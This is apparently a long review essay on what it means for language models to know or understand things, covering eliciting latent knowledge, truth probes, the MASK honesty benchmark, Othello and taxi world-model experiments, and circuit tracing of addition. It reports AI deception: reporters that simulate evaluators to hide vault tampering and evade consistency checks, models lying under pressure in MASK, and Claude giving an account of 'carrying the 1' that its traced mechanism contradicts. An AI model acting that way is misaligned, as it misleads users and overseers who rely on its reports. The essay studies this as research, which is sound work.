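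One possible remedy is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the predictor gives certain plans a 49% chance of leading to tampering and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief. The diamond will look safe in about half of the predicted videos. The owner doesn't understand these plans and gives each event a 1% chance. When the video shows the diamond, a human simulator therefore assigns equal probability to the two explanations. It reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both together, since either one is enough to explain the video. A direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such link. The owner could penalise the link without knowing where the diamond is. But Christiano and colleagues also describe how a reporter could get around this check by starting from the simulator's answers and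 adjusting them until the link disappears.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies on feedback and considers only the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Even if all the feedback is correct, training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluators. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same reports but no measurement of sunshine, so they can't reward the AI for being right about sunshine, only for giving answers that they would judge right.

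The word "certain" matters because the theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator, which might be small in practice. The theorem also leaves room for methods that look inside the system, as much of the experimental work tries to do.

### What "knows" means in the vault

Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to get one until somebody solves the problem. Instead they list signs that together strongly suggest a system knew the better answer:

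- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, and the two possible answers are very different.
- People roughly understand the effects of the thing in question, and the system understands how people talk about it.
- The thing makes a difference to how well the system does its task.
- Some feature of the system's computation reliably goes with the thing, and the system does better because of this.
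- That same feature helps the system in the particular case under discussion.

The predictor in the vault example shows all of these signs. Whether the diamond is there is a plain question, and the predictor needs something that tracks tampering to predict the video.

They contrast this with an AI that explains flu by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air. Suppose the overseers ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Intuitively, the AI should say yes if the guests caught flu and no if somebody poisoned them. But the overseers' idea of miasma is too crude for either answer to be clearly right, so Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake here against a training method.

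They can leave the word vague because they are looking for counterexamples, and one clear case of a system hiding what it knows is enough to defeat a proposal. Someone who claims to have extracted a system's knowledge has a harder task, because she has to say which of the things she extracted were knowledge.

### What the best Go program knows

A discussion on the AI Alignment Forum shows how hard that is, even for a program that only plays a board game. In *Challenge*, DanielFilan (2021) dared readers to know everything the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded should be able to say, without playing the game out, how the program would respond to an opponent who copied its moves. DanielFilan considered it part of the challenge to work out what it means for such a program to know something.

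The commenter ESRogs pointed out that the best program might be an instruction to train a network for a million years and then play Go. ESRogs would know more about Go than this program at the start, but much less after the million years. DanielFilan replied that the program knows whatever the trained network knows, and that it certainly knows the rules. He also suggested that a program may know different things at different times.

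The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so a program that contained only the rules could find that move if it had unlimited time. Crediting a program with knowing everything it could work out has the odd result that such a program knows how to play perfectly before it calculates anything. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world.

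Another commenter, Richard Ngo, asked DanielFilan to restate the challenge without "know". Ngo's own definition was that a system knows something if it has a mental model that fits reality fairly well and the thing "can be fairly easily extracted" from it. This excludes the million years of training. Ngo thought that, by this definition, a trained network knows a lot about Go, much as a dog knows a lot about running, but that the algorithm that trains it does not even know the rules, just as evolution doesn't know what dying is.

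DanielFilan objected that a training program simulates games and determines the winner, so anyone could easily extract the rules from it. Ngo answered that such a program was too simple to have a mental model. He argued that knowing requires some flexibility and generality, since otherwise even rocks would "know" the laws of physics. He added that it is more informative to say that quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, sorts lists than to say that it "knows" how to sort them.

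The two agreed about what the training program does, so their dispute over whether it knows the rules was verbal. But the question of further computation affects experiments. A predictor might contain enough information to deduce that a camera was faulty without ever making the deduction. If a researcher attached a powerful second network that made the deduction itself, its correct answer would not show that the predictor had already deduced it. Researchers therefore usually prefer simple probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum of the numbers they read. "Fairly easily" still has no exact limit, so two researchers can run the same probe and disagree about whether the model or the probe deduced the answer.

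### Looking for truth without being told what is true

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model holds true without labelling any answers as right or wrong. Labels from people might teach a probe to track what people believe, so they relied on logic instead. If "Paris is the capital of France" is true, its denial is false, whatever anyone thinks.

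Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The researchers record the model's internal activity on both texts and adjust the recordings so that the words "yes" and "no" don't give the answers away. A probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p₁ for "yes" and p₂ for "no". Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

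L = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give L = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were right about four percentage points more often than the models' own. One model seemed to know one thing and say another when the researchers put misleading text with wrong answers before the questions. Its accuracy fell by up to 9.5 points, but the probe's did not fall.

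*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this method alongside probes trained on labelled statements. The trained probes did well on similar statements but failed on simple negations of them. A probe that classifies "Paris is the capital of France" correctly but not "Paris is not the capital of France" has probably found something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search produced probes that made L small, as intended, but were often not much better than guessing.

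Levinstein and Herrmann also objected in principle that many properties other than truth, such as being what most people believe, belong to exactly one of a statement and its denial. A probe that detected one of these would also make L small. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by adding the opinion of an invented character called Alice to film reviews given to models. The probe was supposed to detect whether the review was favourable but often detected Alice's opinion instead, which makes it another example of the human simulator.

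### Facts that a model ranks correctly but never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, started from a definition of knowledge that allows degrees. For each question they collected right and wrong answers, paired every right answer with every wrong one, and gave each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the question is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

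Two wordings of the right answer and five wrong answers make ten right-wrong pairs, so a model that orders eight of them correctly has K = 0.8. The researchers calculated K twice. External K used scores from the probabilities in the model's output. Internal K used scores from a probe they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If internal K is higher, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

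In three small open models, internal K was 40% higher on average, enough to raise a score from 0.50 to 0.70. On some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One would expect ranking answers to be easier than producing them, since people often recognise a name that they can't recall. Because both versions of K rank the same answers, this difference doesn't explain the gap between them. However, the probe learned from labelled answers and may combine information in a way that the model never does.

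Nothing in this experiment gave the models a reason to hide an answer, so "hidden" doesn't imply dishonesty here. An engineer could also address the problem differently, by having a model produce many answers and using the probe to pick the best one, although this can't recover an answer that isn't among them.

### Asking first and applying pressure afterwards

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare a model's answers instead of using probes. They first ask it neutral questions to find out what it believes. If it answers consistently, they treat the answer as its belief, and if it doesn't, they record no belief. They then ask in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else. In one case, the instructions make the model a public-relations assistant for the Fyre Festival, a 2017 luxury event whose organiser went to prison for fraud, and a user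 asks whether the festival cheated its customers. They count the response as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answer, but not if it dodges the question.

Of the thirty models tested, many leading ones lied in between a fifth and three-fifths of the cases. Larger models answered the neutral questions more accurately but weren't more honest under pressure. A benchmark that only compared answers with the facts couldn't have separated accuracy from honesty. For example, a model that consistently but wrongly called the festival a success when asked neutrally, and told the user the same, would be inaccurate but honest. These figures describe models from early 2025 and earlier, most of which developers have since replaced.

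The user in these cases asks a factual question and may act on the reply, so the models differ from an actor who denies a crime on stage, who isn't lying. A critic could still say that the models were only playing the part they were given, but people who work in public relations can lie too. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements had been lies, it usually agreed that they had. It therefore probably wasn't confused about the facts, although it could have reached that answer by reading the conversation, as an outsider would.

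The three experiments use "know" and "say" for rather different things:

| Study | What stands for "knows" | What stands for "says" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A probe's consistent sorting of "yes" and "no" texts | The model's own answer | About 4 percentage points in accuracy |
| Gekhman and colleagues | A probe's ranking of right above wrong answers | The ranking by output probability | 40% on average, in relative terms |
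| Ren and colleagues | The same answer to several neutral questions | The answer under pressure | Contradictions in roughly 20–60% of cases for many leading models |

A model could have any one of these gaps without the others. For example, a model that lies about the festival may have no hidden knowledge in Gekhman's sense, because it readily gives the true answer when nobody pressures it.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

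Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for saying that a probe has found something like a belief. In their account, an internal state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Contrast-consistent search meets some of the conditions better than others.

| Condition | What it asks | How contrast-consistent search does |
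|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is the state right about things the model should be able to get right? | Better than the model's own answers in the original tests, often close to guessing in later ones |
| Coherence | Do the states for related statements fit together logically? | Training forces "yes" and "no" to fit, but tests nothing else |
| Uniformity | Does the same kind of state represent truth across different subjects? | Probes often carried over to new sets of questions, but may follow Alice in place of truth |
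| Use | Does the model rely on the state when it produces output? | The original experiments don't show this |

Training makes the probe's two probabilities add up to one, so the fact that they do is little evidence that the model itself is coherent. A better test would check something the probe wasn't trained to do, such as whether it ever rates "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" as more likely than "Rome is in Spain".

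To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Millière and Buckner describe a case in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which shows that it had been using that information.

This test is harder to apply to a model that says the opposite of what it is supposed to believe, because a liar also needs to know the truth in order to avoid saying it. Suppose a model has hidden a key in the red box and tells everyone who asks that it is in the blue one. A researcher could change the model's internal state from "red" to "blue". If the model used that state to choose its lie, it should now send people to the red box. If it said "blue" out of habit, it would keep saying "blue", and the state might be information that it never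 used. But the model could also use the state elsewhere, for example in planning how to get the key back, so the researcher would have to check its other behaviour before concluding that the state was unused.

### "A probe recovers it but the output omits it"

The three questions from the first section have fairly definite answers here. When researchers say that a model "knows" something it doesn't say, they mean that it has information its answer leaves out or contradicts. Most of their disagreements would remain without the word. Levinstein and Herrmann make a testable prediction that certain probes will fail on negations. Whether a system trained on easy cases becomes a translator or a simulator is also a question about how it will behave in hard cases. Friedl and colleagues state the whole problem in terms of a system's causal model of its environment, and say that they use "knowledge"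 only in a common-sense way.

"A probe recovers it but the output omits it" is not an adequate replacement for "the model knows but doesn't say". It doesn't cover the MASK results, which involve no probe and can be described as "the model says one thing when asked neutrally and the opposite under pressure". It fits the other two experiments better, but it applies to far too much. A probe could probably recover the number of commas in a question from a model's activity, and hardly any answer mentions commas. More seriously, it would describe the vault's predictor the same way whether the information about tampering guided its predictions or was merely present. Someone who says that the predictor *knows* about the tampering expects the information to affect other things the system does, such as choosing plans that keep the camera from showing the theft. That expectation is the best reason for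 keeping the word, because using the information in this way is what makes the case dangerous.

But the replacement can include that expectation too: "a probe recovers it, changing it changes what the system predicts and plans, and the output omits it". A researcher who has established all of this can predict what the system will do and choose a remedy, and being told that the system also knows would not help her do either. This seems to be the stronger argument, provided that people actually use the long version. The short one drops the part about use, for which the probe experiments had the least evidence. The long version still leaves out blame. Whether a model that contradicts itself under pressure has lied, in the sense in which a person lies, may depend on whether it can intend to deceive, and no result about probes settles that.

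The owner of the vault has to decide whether to trust a report that the diamond is safe. If the system has no information about tampering, she should buy more sensors. If it has the information but reports only what she would believe anyway, it may fool any new sensors too, and she should change the training or read the information directly from the system. To find out, she could stage thefts that she can check but that a person watching the video would miss, and compare the reports with what the system does next. A shopkeeper with a recalled kettle can do much the same by adding the recall to the chatbot's information and asking again, once as a customer and once as an engineer.

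## Game boards and street maps: understanding as an internal model of the world

The probes in the previous section tested for single pieces of information, such as whether a statement is true. Some researchers look for a model of something larger, such as a whole board, city or solar system. They call this a world model, and some of them use "has a world model" as a more precise way of saying "understands". In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa says that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a machine to understand something. He would judge a machine by whether it reliably shows a world model, which he describes as a stable but flexible framework that lets it generalise and reason in unfamiliar conditions.

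The idea that understanding means having an internal model of the world is close to the model-based account of understanding. Two experiments have served as evidence on opposite sides of the question of whether networks form such models. A network trained on a board game seemed to have a model of the board, while networks trained on taxi routes seemed to have no coherent map of the city.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

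Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, black can open on C5 because the white disc on D5 then lies between C5 and a black disc on E5. To tell whether a move is legal, a player needs to know the current colours of the discs around it, which keep changing.

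Li and colleagues built a small network called Othello-GPT, with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of a game of Othello. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They didn't tell it the rules or how the squares are arranged. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

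They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares. On its own, this is weak evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because the probe was itself a small neural network and might have computed part of the board from traces of the moves. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. It was wrong about a quarter of the squares, which is much worse than on the trained network but better than the 47% error from always answering "empty". So even an untrained network preserves some information that a probe can use.

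Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board that the probe reads. They gave the network part of a game, changed its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and let it continue. If the network uses the represented board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board, even where the real game forbids them. In 1,000 such cases, the researchers counted an error whenever the network predicted a move that was illegal on the altered board or missed one that was legal. The average was 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, they altered the board to a position that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions never appeared in the network's training, so it seems to apply something like the rules to whatever board its activity represents.

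### "Mine" and "yours"

Simple probes, which can only compute weighted sums, got at least 20% of the squares wrong in this experiment, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the encoding is simple but uses categories other than black and white. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc therefore alternates between "mine" and "yours" from move to move, and a weighted sum can't correct for this. Simple probes trained on the new categories got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with about 75% for probes trained on colours.

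A probe this simple can hardly have computed the board state by itself, so the result strengthens the case that the network did. It also made interventions easier, since adding a single direction to the network's activity turned "yours" into "mine" and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier simple probes failed only because the researchers had labelled the discs differently from how the network represents them, which is a reason to be cautious about negative results.

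Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a shortcut is enough by then, since few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Changing the represented board late in a game still changed the predicted moves, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

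### A board computed by many small rules

Neither experiment explains how the network works out the board from the moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the LessWrong forum, argues that the network uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is that if somebody has just played on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are probably the opponent's. When this rule is wrong, later layers correct the error. The researchers also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the network's layers, they found single units that detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

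The network could still have a world model if this is true, because the rules are a proposal about how it computes its representation of the board, and the interventions show that it uses that representation. The researchers also allow that the network might contain a single compact algorithm in addition to the rules.

Commenters questioned the contrast between rules and an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer did them all at once, they would look like a heap of unrelated rules, even though a short description could generate them. Another noted that updating a board one move at a time can take 60 steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers. If the two sides accept the same rules and disagree only about whether they count as an algorithm, their dispute is verbal. The researchers do suggest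 checking whether the network's rare illegal predictions come from unusual positions that its rules handle badly.

### Two routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to distrust a high rate of legal moves as evidence that a system tracks the board. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand, until every column is full. A system that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible much later, so a good test has to check sequences of several moves.

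The researchers trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random wandering. Given new starts and destinations, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the networks' activity with at least 91% accuracy.

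The main test was whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. Suppose one driver goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and they reach the same corner with the same destination ahead. Both can then continue in the same ways. Vafa and colleagues had a network write 30 continuations of the first route, then checked whether it gave every step of each continuation a probability of at least 1% after the second route. If any step fell below 1%, the network failed for that pair of routes. The network trained on shortest routes passed 10% of the time, the one trained on traffic 5%, and the one trained on wandering 50%.

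The test is strict. If a network accepted 93% of continuations after both routes, and its failures were independent, it would pass with probability 0.93³⁰, or about 11%. A low score therefore shows that a network is inconsistent, but doesn't measure how inconsistent it is.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that the networks' routes implied. Their program traced each route on the real map as far as it could and added a street only when the route required one. For the wandering network, the resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that crossed above existing streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to real routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan. But the researchers made the strange map by forcing all of the network's answers onto one fixed set of intersections, rather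 than finding it inside the network, and a network could produce such answers without containing any single map.

Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. Even with a 50% chance, the wandering network still produced valid routes 97% of the time. Its reconstructed map was full of impossible streets, so an incoherent map does not by itself predict trouble with detours. The wandering network had also scored almost perfectly on a test of whether a network distinguishes between different places, while the other two had done badly.

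### Running the taxi tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two of Li's networks, the one trained on random games and another trained on games from human championships. The table combines their results with Li's. "Detours" means that at each step there was a 10% chance that the network's choice was replaced with another legal one.

| Network and training data | Legal next step | Position read by a probe | Same position treated alike | Valid despite detours |
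|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Taxi, varying traffic | Almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Taxi, random wandering | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 91% of squares | 0% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98% of squares | 98% | 97% |

The experiments are consistent with each other. The Othello network that became famous as evidence for world models passes the taxi tests, and the taxi networks do well on the kind of probe that supported the claim about Othello. Li and colleagues measured whether a network represents the current position and uses that representation. Vafa and colleagues measured whether a network's outputs depend on the current position in a consistent way. They didn't intervene on the taxi networks, so their study doesn't show whether those networks use the information about the current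 intersection that a probe can read.

The larger difference in the table is between random and purposeful training data. Random games reach the same position through many different orders of moves, so training on them more strongly favors treating those orders alike. Expert games and shortest routes offer less variety. However, a network that fails the test may still have an internal board. A network trained to predict experts' moves might do better by using the way the players reached a position as a clue to their style. It could then treat two openings that lead to the same position differently, even if it represented that position perfectly.

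### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might represent something accurately and still fail to draw on it in a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this with planets. They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and it learned to predict the next position almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

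F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network worked out orbits from masses and distances, some examples of forces should have been enough for it to predict others. It predicted them badly.

The researchers then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them was

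F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which makes the force depend on one mass and not on the distance at all. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law all five times. The network need not have learned any of the five strange formulas, since the program will fit a formula to any set of predictions. The finding is that no single law described what the network did.

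The network may not have represented a planet's mass because mass has almost no effect on the planet's path in these simulations. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. However, Kepler predicted orbits very accurately without a law of gravitation. A network that represented orbits as ellipses would fail a test for Newton's laws, but it would still represent something about the solar system. The researchers acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model specified in advance.

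They also applied the method to new Othello networks, which scored poorly. Networks they trained to output the whole board often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The researchers concluded that these networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves. But learning to predict moves helped with a new task that also depends on the board, saying which colour had more discs. A network that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

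### From one game to general language models

Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights and covers one game. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, it may be too large for its task, so it could store rules that a typical language model would have to replace with something more general. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but Yuan and Søgaard also trained their models on Othello.

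The result does bear on the octopus argument, which holds that text alone lacks the information needed to connect words with things. Othello-GPT learned only from strings of symbols, yet it developed a usable representation of the board they described. But a list of moves determines the board completely, while ordinary text leaves out most of what it is about, and some of it is false. The experiment therefore shows that training on symbols can produce a model of what they describe, but not how much of the world a language model can recover from books and web pages.

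Direct tests of large models are few and small. Vafa and colleagues gave chatbots clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. In the 2025 study, three newer models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, without being told that the values were forces. Their predictions for the rest of the path were mostly poor. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are stronger. As recently as May 2026, *Three-in-One World Model*, a marketing paper, called it "a central open question" whether language models acquire world models through language modelling alone, and used the Othello experiments as its main example of evidence that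 they might.

### Is "world model" any clearer than "understands"?

The three questions from the first section have clear answers for these experiments. Li and colleagues claimed that their network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues claimed that their taxi networks' answers do not fit a single map. These claims do not conflict when stated without the terms "world model" or "understands".

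Some decisions depend on these results. A company planning to use such a network for navigation would need to know how it copes with closed roads, and should prefer the one trained on wandering, even though its map is nonsense. A physicist hoping to discover a new law by studying a network that predicts her data would care more about the orbit experiment, because it shows that near-perfect predictions don't guarantee that the network contains a law to extract.

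The term "world model" is less settled than these experiments suggest. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes several definitions. One requires representations that are "persistent, stable, updatable". Othello-GPT might not qualify, since it recomputes the board from the full list of moves instead of updating a stored one. Another says world models go beyond language models "by understanding spatial relationships and physical interactions", which relies on the very word that "world model" was supposed to replace. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) uses the term for an alternative to language models, whereas *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies it to language models built for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Differing definitions may therefore confuse arguments about whether language models "have world models" just as easily as arguments about whether they understand.

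Researchers who mean roughly the same thing can still reach different conclusions because they choose different tests. In the Othello research, the interventions and the comparison of move orders provided evidence for a world model, while the 2025 method provided evidence against one. This partly repeats the disagreement between Dr Decode, who looks inside a system, and Dr Benchmark, who looks at what it gets right.

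The term "world model" still has one advantage over "understanding", which is that it leads people to ask what is being modeled. Vafa and colleagues give an exact answer in their 2025 paper. They define a world model by a set of possible states and a function φ that assigns a state to every input. If φ(x) = φ(y), as with two routes to the same corner, a network that has learned the world model should treat x and y alike. Anyone who accepts this definition can test a network against it and may be surprised by the result, whereas the claim that a network "understands Manhattan" doesn't come with a test of this kind.

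The claim that a language model has a world model is easier to test than the claim that it understands something, but only if someone can list the states of that world. People can do this for a board, a street map or a simulated solar system. For the AI therapist in the first section, they would have to list the possible states of a patient's anxiety and say which conversations lead to the same state. Until someone can do that, testing whether the therapist has a world model of anxiety is no easier than testing whether it understands anxiety.

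## Adding two numbers: what remains to dispute when the mechanism is known

Everyone agrees on the answer to 36 + 59, whereas nobody can list the states of a patient's anxiety. Researchers have traced how several networks reach such answers, in more detail than for almost any other task. If people disagree about whether a model "understands" only because they lack the facts, they should agree in the case of addition.

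### From memory to a method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. In their task the count started again at 113, so 100 + 50 gave 37. The network trained repeatedly on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

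After about 1,400 passes through these sums, the network had memorised them and got them all right, but it did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums hardly changed for thousands of passes, then rose sharply to nearly 100% at around 10,000. Researchers call this kind of late success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it treats numbers as angles. Imagine 113 positions spaced evenly round a circle, about 3.19° apart. The number 100 lies at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. Together they make 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, and 117.9° is the position of 37. Going round the circle takes care of starting again at 113. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, which it can combine by a rule from school trigonometry:

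cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on this circle 36 and 38 score 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could make the network choose the wrong answer. A circle with bigger steps separates neighbours better. If each step covers 44.6°, 14 times as far, 38 scores only 0.71. But eight of these steps make almost a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998.

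The network avoids this problem by using five circles with different step sizes and combining their scores. The table shows three of the circles, with their scores weighted equally for simplicity.

| Possible answer to 100 + 50 | Steps of 44.6° | Steps of 111.5° | Steps of 165.7° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.97 | −0.6 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.4 |
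| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.3 |

A wrong answer can do well on one or two circles, but only the right one gets full marks on all of them.

The researchers confirmed this by removing the five circles' contribution to the output, which left the network doing no better than chance. When they removed everything else instead, it did slightly better than before. They also looked at earlier stages of training and found that the network had begun to build the circles soon after it finished memorising, long before its answers to unseen sums improved. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the circles need smaller weights than a memorised list does. The sudden improvement came when the penalty removed what was left of the list.

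In the terms of the first section, the network began as LOOK-UP, the table, and ended as EQUATION, the formula, and in between it was partly both. Suppose Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode examine it after 9,000 passes. It still does badly on unseen sums, so Dr Benchmark says that it doesn't understand this kind of addition. Dr Decode finds the circles and says that it does, although the memorised answers interfere. They agree about what is inside the network, how it scores today and what more training will do, and disagree only about when to start saying that it understands.

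This network only did addition, and other methods are possible. Four repeat runs produced circles with other step sizes, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms for the same task. Researchers therefore have to study a language model separately to find out what it does.

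### Tracing a single answer

A language model is much harder to take apart, partly because a single unit in it often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one particular answer and of how much each contributed to the next. They make it in five steps:

1. They train a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the components that seemed important for recalling facts about the Eiffel Tower. The substitute consists of features, up to 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a small fraction are active at any moment, and many stand for something a person can recognise.
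2. They run the model on one prompt and note which features are active. The substitute never matches the model exactly, so they add correction terms for whatever it misses. They also copy from the original model how information moves between words.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. This is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so a feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.
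4. They discard the features and connections that matter least. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Typically they keep about a tenth of the features and corrections and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explains. They then label what remains and group similar features by hand.
5. They change the same features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

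The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which could reach the same answer by a different method. Even a correct graph is incomplete, because it shows what information the model moved from one word to another but not why.

### 36 + 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main paths running side by side. One deals in rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path looks only at the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. Together the two paths leave one answer, 95. The estimate doesn't have to be good, since 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to anything between 90 and 100. (There is also a path of medium precision.)

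Most of the interventions had the expected effect. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 or a final 9, the whole last-digit path weakened but the estimate of size mostly remained. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens from the original sum. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

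The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no written-out sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a list of academic references, where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The original feature was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when each measurement period would end. The periods lasted about 39 minutes, and one began at six minutes past the hour.

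This is good evidence that the model is not simply repeating a memorised "36 + 59 = 95", because that sum would not help it date a volume of *Polymer*.

### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it does give 95. But when the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, with the estimate and the last digit on separate paths, and found no carrying in the graph.

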